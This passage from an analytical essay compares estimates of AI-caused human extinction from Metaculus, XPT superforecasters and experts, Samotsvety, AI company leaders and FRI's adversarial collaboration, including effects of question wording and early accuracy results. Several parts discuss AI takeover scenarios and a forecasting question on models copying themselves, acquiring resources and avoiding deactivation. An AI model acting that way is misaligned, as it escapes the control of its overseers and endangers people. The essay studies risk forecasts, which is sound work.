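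The apparent rise in catastrophe risk since Hadshar's comparison is also partly an artefact. Metaculus computes one forecast from everyone's answers and another that gives more weight to people with better records. The weighted forecast for an AI catastrophe was 3.06% in June 2022 and 6.16% in September 2023, so the 3.99% was probably weighted too, whereas the figures in the table are not. At one point the plain forecasts implied a 12% chance of losing 95% of humanity from any cause, while the weighted ones implied less than 4%. Both the 3.06% and the 6.16% are weighted, so the rise between them suggests that worry about AI did grow after the release of ChatGPT.

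Metaculus also has a separate question on whether humans will go extinct by 2100 from any cause. The forecast has varied between 0.3% and 1%, no higher than the XPT superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes. Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that the superforecasters' extinction figure is too low. Its extinction forecast is still consistent with the chain, because nearly everyone could die without humanity going extinct.

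### Should anyone trust Metaculus on 2100?

Lifland gives Metaculus little weight on AI. The site rewards people for forecasting on many questions, so most forecasts are shallow, and he guesses that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus is also open to anyone, while Samotsvety selects people with good track records. Weighting forecasters by track record partly addresses this, but on resolved questions the weighted forecasts have done only slightly better than the unweighted ones.

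Metaculus users raise a different objection as a joke. As in the XPT, nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, so forecasters get the most points by giving the lowest probability allowed. If people acted on this, the forecasts would be too low.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone can expect to enjoy those points. One user estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given forecaster is alive then, and a 15% chance that such a person still cares. Together these give odds of about one in 10,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation to misreport. The scoring therefore gives people almost no reason either to lie or to think hard. Defenders also point out that Metaculus's mistakes are easy to see because its forecasts are public and numerical, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody can check.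 This is fair, but it justifies more distrust of the other sources rather than trust in Metaculus.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

The leaders of AI companies have given some of the highest figures in circulation, usually when an interviewer asks for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. These are the statements with a number attached, newest first:

- In September 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave AI about a 90% chance of turning out well and a 10% chance of turning out badly. He was speaking to China Media Group, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026).
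- Earlier that month, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10% to 20% risk that AI would one day cause humanity's disappearance, as Guénet (2026), in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire*, reported. This is second-hand.
- In July 2026, *The Economist* asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots ending humanity was still 10% to 20%. He didn't dispute it, and said he would board a rocket with the same odds of exploding (赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, has the exchange in Chinese).
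- On 17 September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
- In July 2023, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that this would go wrong.

None of these quotations includes a year by which the bad outcome would happen, and only Musk's figures from July and from Cruz are clearly about the end of humanity.

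Other remarks did not include a number. On 1 December 2026, Musk said the chance of a runaway superintelligence killing all or nearly all humans was not zero, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of it or if one person, company or country used it to dominate everyone else (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He also told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable. In July he had called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" but refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

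Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called that month for "urgent action" before AGI arrives (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In January, Amodei (2026) had described the dangers of powerful AI at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

### Why these are not survey answers

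Nobody asked these people a fixed question. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. In the July interview, Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years, but he thought the most likely result was great benefit for everyone. If any permanent loss of control counts as doom, his p(doom) would have to be well above 20%.

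Figures also change as people repeat them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), who argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such numbers have no data behind them, misreports his time frame as "by 2030". Lists of estimates similarly present Amodei's figure for things going "really, really badly" as the chance of human extinction.

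Hubinger's statement is specific enough to compare with the XPT, where the median superforecaster gave extinction a 0.03% chance by 2050. His figure is more than 300 times higher and covers a period that ends sooner. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further in a talk in November 2026. He gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misalignment would prevent people from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage (quoted in Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). Neither man runs an AI company, and neither figure shows what a typical researcher at these companies believes.

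There is no penalty for a bad estimate either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

The leaders' interests could push their answers up or down. A high figure makes the product sound powerful and can support regulation that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But a warning that a company's product might kill everyone could also deter investors, and a company that wants to avoid strict laws has reason to play down the danger. Altman gave his "very low" estimate on Capitol Hill,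 on a trip to meet lawmakers and officials.

Amodei's figures have been fairly steady since 2023, which makes it less likely that he adjusts them to each audience. But a steady public position is not necessarily a careful forecast. Even if every leader is sincere, their views are a poor guide to those of everyone who understands the technology, because someone who thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone would probably not run an AI company.

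## Tests of why the estimates differ

FRI collected two more sets of forecasts that help to explain the disagreement. After the tournament, it asked XPT participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people sceptical about AI risk, including nine superforecasters from the XPT, and 11 people concerned about it, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

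FRI picked these people because they disagreed. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and FRI expected the others to put it above 10%. The size of the gap therefore reflects how FRI chose them, but it is useful to see how much the gap shrinks when the question changes.

### How late they expected AGI

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2090 has reason to give a low probability of extinction by 2100. Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines gives the superforecasters' 2022 median probabilities that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists: 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The medians for the five AI experts who answered were 9%, 46% and 87%. In January 2023, Samotsvety forecast probabilities of 31%, 63% and 81% by the same dates for an AI that passes a demanding Turing test. The groups' forecasts were much closer for 2100 than for 2030.

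These dates depend heavily on the definition. In the survey after the tournament, AGI meant cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the AI experts gave it 20%. Yet in the tournament, the superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

Asking everyone to assume AGI by 2070 avoids part of this problem. The table shows how that assumption affected the XPT's extinction forecasts, with Samotsvety's nearest figures beside them. The XPT figures cover only the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered the later survey, so the superforecasters' starting estimate is 0.225% instead of 0.38%.

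| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Samotsvety | Samotsvety ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 25% | 111 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 38% | 38 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 38% | 13 |

The outcomes differ. Samotsvety's figures are for AI takeover (25%) and existential catastrophe (38%), and people could survive either. The 38% appears twice because Samotsvety gave only one conditional forecast. The comparison with 2200 is fairer if its members did not treat 2100 as a cut-off.

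Subject to those reservations, assuming AGI cuts the gap from about 110-fold to 38-fold, and extending the forecast by another century cuts it to about 13-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together remove nearly half of the original gap. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 25 to 35, because Samotsvety's figure rises too. Between the superforecasters and the XPT's own AI experts, who answered the same questions, the ratio falls from 9 to 6 with the first change and to 2.3 with both.

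The additional century does more here than the earlier AGI. A rough calculation shows why dates for AGI alone can't do much. If the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and extinction a 1% chance in that case, this accounts for 0.13 points of their 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the other 87% of futures, where the risk is then about 0.11%. Giving them the AI experts' 20% chance of AGI instead would produce 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.11%, or 0.29%. (Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, so this is only a guide.)

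Even the rise to 1% may be partly an artefact of the question's wording. As Hadshar quotes it, the later question was about "human extinction" and didn't say that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% and the experts' was 6%, the same figures the two groups gave when told to assume AGI. People who took the later question literally may have included nuclear war and pandemics without changing their minds much about AI.

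The 2023 project is also evidence against AGI dates as the main explanation. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, robots to lag behind software, and companies to adopt the technology slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. So the superforecasters' low figures come more from expecting a long delay between capable AI and dangerous AI than from expecting AGI to arrive late.

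### Whether anyone survives

Many people could survive an AI takeover. An AI that controlled the world economy would have little reason to let it collapse, and supporting some humans might take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources. It might also avoid killing people while it still needed human allies. Samotsvety's forecasts include takeovers with many survivors, but the XPT's extinction question excludes them.

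One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project, thought extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes overall. If Samotsvety's members agreed, their 25% would become 5% for extinction, about 22 times the superforecasters' 0.225%. Their conditional 38% would become 7.6%, about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 3% by 2200. Differences in definitions and dates would then explain most of the gap between the two groups. But the ratio is one person's estimate, and nobody asked Samotsvety to forecast extinction separately.

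The concerned participants in the 2023 project expected extinction to make up a large share of the risk. Their 20% estimate was for existential catastrophe, defined narrowly as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. In a separate survey, their median estimates were 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 and 3% for AI doing so unintentionally. The sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%.

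FRI also asked both groups about AI killing more than 60% of humans within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a 32-fold difference, compared with a 167-fold difference for existential catastrophe. The sceptics' doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors therefore account for roughly a factor of five. The remaining 32-fold difference supports Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion that the groups disagree about more than whether a small number of people would survive.

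The groups came much closer when FRI widened both the outcome and the period. It asked about a cluster of bad results from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average evaluation of their lives below 4 out of 10. These are medians, so the periods don't add up exactly to the totals:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
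| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Timing is clearly part of the disagreement between the two sides, since most of the sceptics' risk comes after 2100. But their similar totals may also be made up of different outcomes. For a large drop in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. Extinction makes up much more of the concerned group's total. Also, nobody has shown any skill at forecasting as far ahead as the year 3023.

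### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest change in any of these estimates came from changing how people were asked to write their answer. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for AI extinction fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

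Neither answer looks like a settled belief. With the new format, the same sample put extinction from any cause at 1 in 15 million, hundreds of times lower than the XPT's estimate for natural causes alone. The follow-up also changed two things at once, so the examples of rare events may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, or the percentage format may have kept their original answers between 1 and 99. FRI could separate these effects by showing one group the lightning example as 0.0003% and giving another group the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

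The effect is probably much smaller for the XPT's participants, as the FRI employee who commented on the institute's announcement expected. The median superforecaster gave 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, so the percentage format didn't stop superforecasters from using very small numbers. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, many of whom had hardly thought about the subject, seem more susceptible to the effect.

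However, the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker effect would still matter. A tenfold shift, for example, would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.3%. The format could explain the gap between the groups only if it also affected experts more than superforecasters, which is plausible but untested. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) included better methods for eliciting low probabilities among five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and in 2025 it still listed this work as coming soon. It does not appear to have published a repeat of the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

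Wording can also matter for people who are good with numbers, if they know few of the facts. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die with one face that you know has a star and three others that might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. Similarly, two people who know the same things about AI might give different figures if one counts only demonstrated dangers and the other counts every danger they can't rule out. The two answers about the die differ by a factor of four, which is small compared with most of the gaps between estimates here.

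### Eight weeks of argument

McCluskey complained that many superforecasters in the XPT never looked closely at the case for AI risk. In the 2023 project, by contrast, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and related material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

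Afterwards, each group could state the other's best arguments roughly as that group did, but their forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

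This is fairly good evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain these nine superforecasters' low figures. It is weaker evidence about superforecasters in general, because FRI recruited sceptics who had defended their low forecasts well in the XPT, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

FRI also asked the participants to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring the two sides together. The best one concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild"? Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

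| | Risk now | Chance of such a finding | Risk with the finding | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael now differ by 22.7 percentage points. If METR reports these abilities, the difference grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly reacts. If it doesn't, the difference shrinks to 19.2 points. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.2% chance of the finding, so the expected difference is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The best near-term question would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the reduction is about 5%.

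Arithmetic explains some of this. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is 0.1%. FRI also asked each question separately, so several surprises together might move people further. Still, the sceptics reacted mildly to alarming scenarios. Their median would rise only to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030.

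FRI also ranked the questions by how much the answer would change each group's forecasts on average, counting both the size of the change and the chance of the event. Among the questions answerable by 2030, the top one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics' top question was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

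The Forecasting Research Institute traces this to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Such differences in judgment best explain the disagreement that remains once people have agreed on definitions and dates, but the project couldn't show whose judgment was better.

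### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. They included four AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
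| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but both groups expected AI to take longer to win gold at the Olympiad. The experts had predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035, and it happened in July 2025. The four tests are not really independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a person who didn't foresee that would do badly on all of them.

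On climate technology, the experts were less accurate because they expected faster progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly would have made their forecasts more accurate on most of these questions but less accurate on AI.

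The superforecasters did no better than the experts on the XPT's own questions, and did worse on the four AI benchmarks. This weakens the usual case for preferring the superforecasters, which is that they are better at forecasting. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether a capable AI would want to kill people or be able to.

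The more accurate individuals also didn't lean towards either side, as the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. One possible reason is that short-run questions don't separate the two camps very well. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

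A short record would be of limited use even if the questions were much more like the one about extinction. Suppose 38 independent disasters each had a 3% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happened would be 31%. If each had a 0.38% chance, the chance of no disasters would be 87%. Seeing no disasters would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than three to one.

The AI results suggest that in 2022 the superforecasters expected AGI too late, and they no longer expect it much later than experts do. Given their own conditional forecasts, this is a reason to raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% towards 1%. Even 1% would be half of the 2% that the AI experts in the same follow-up group had given without assuming AGI.
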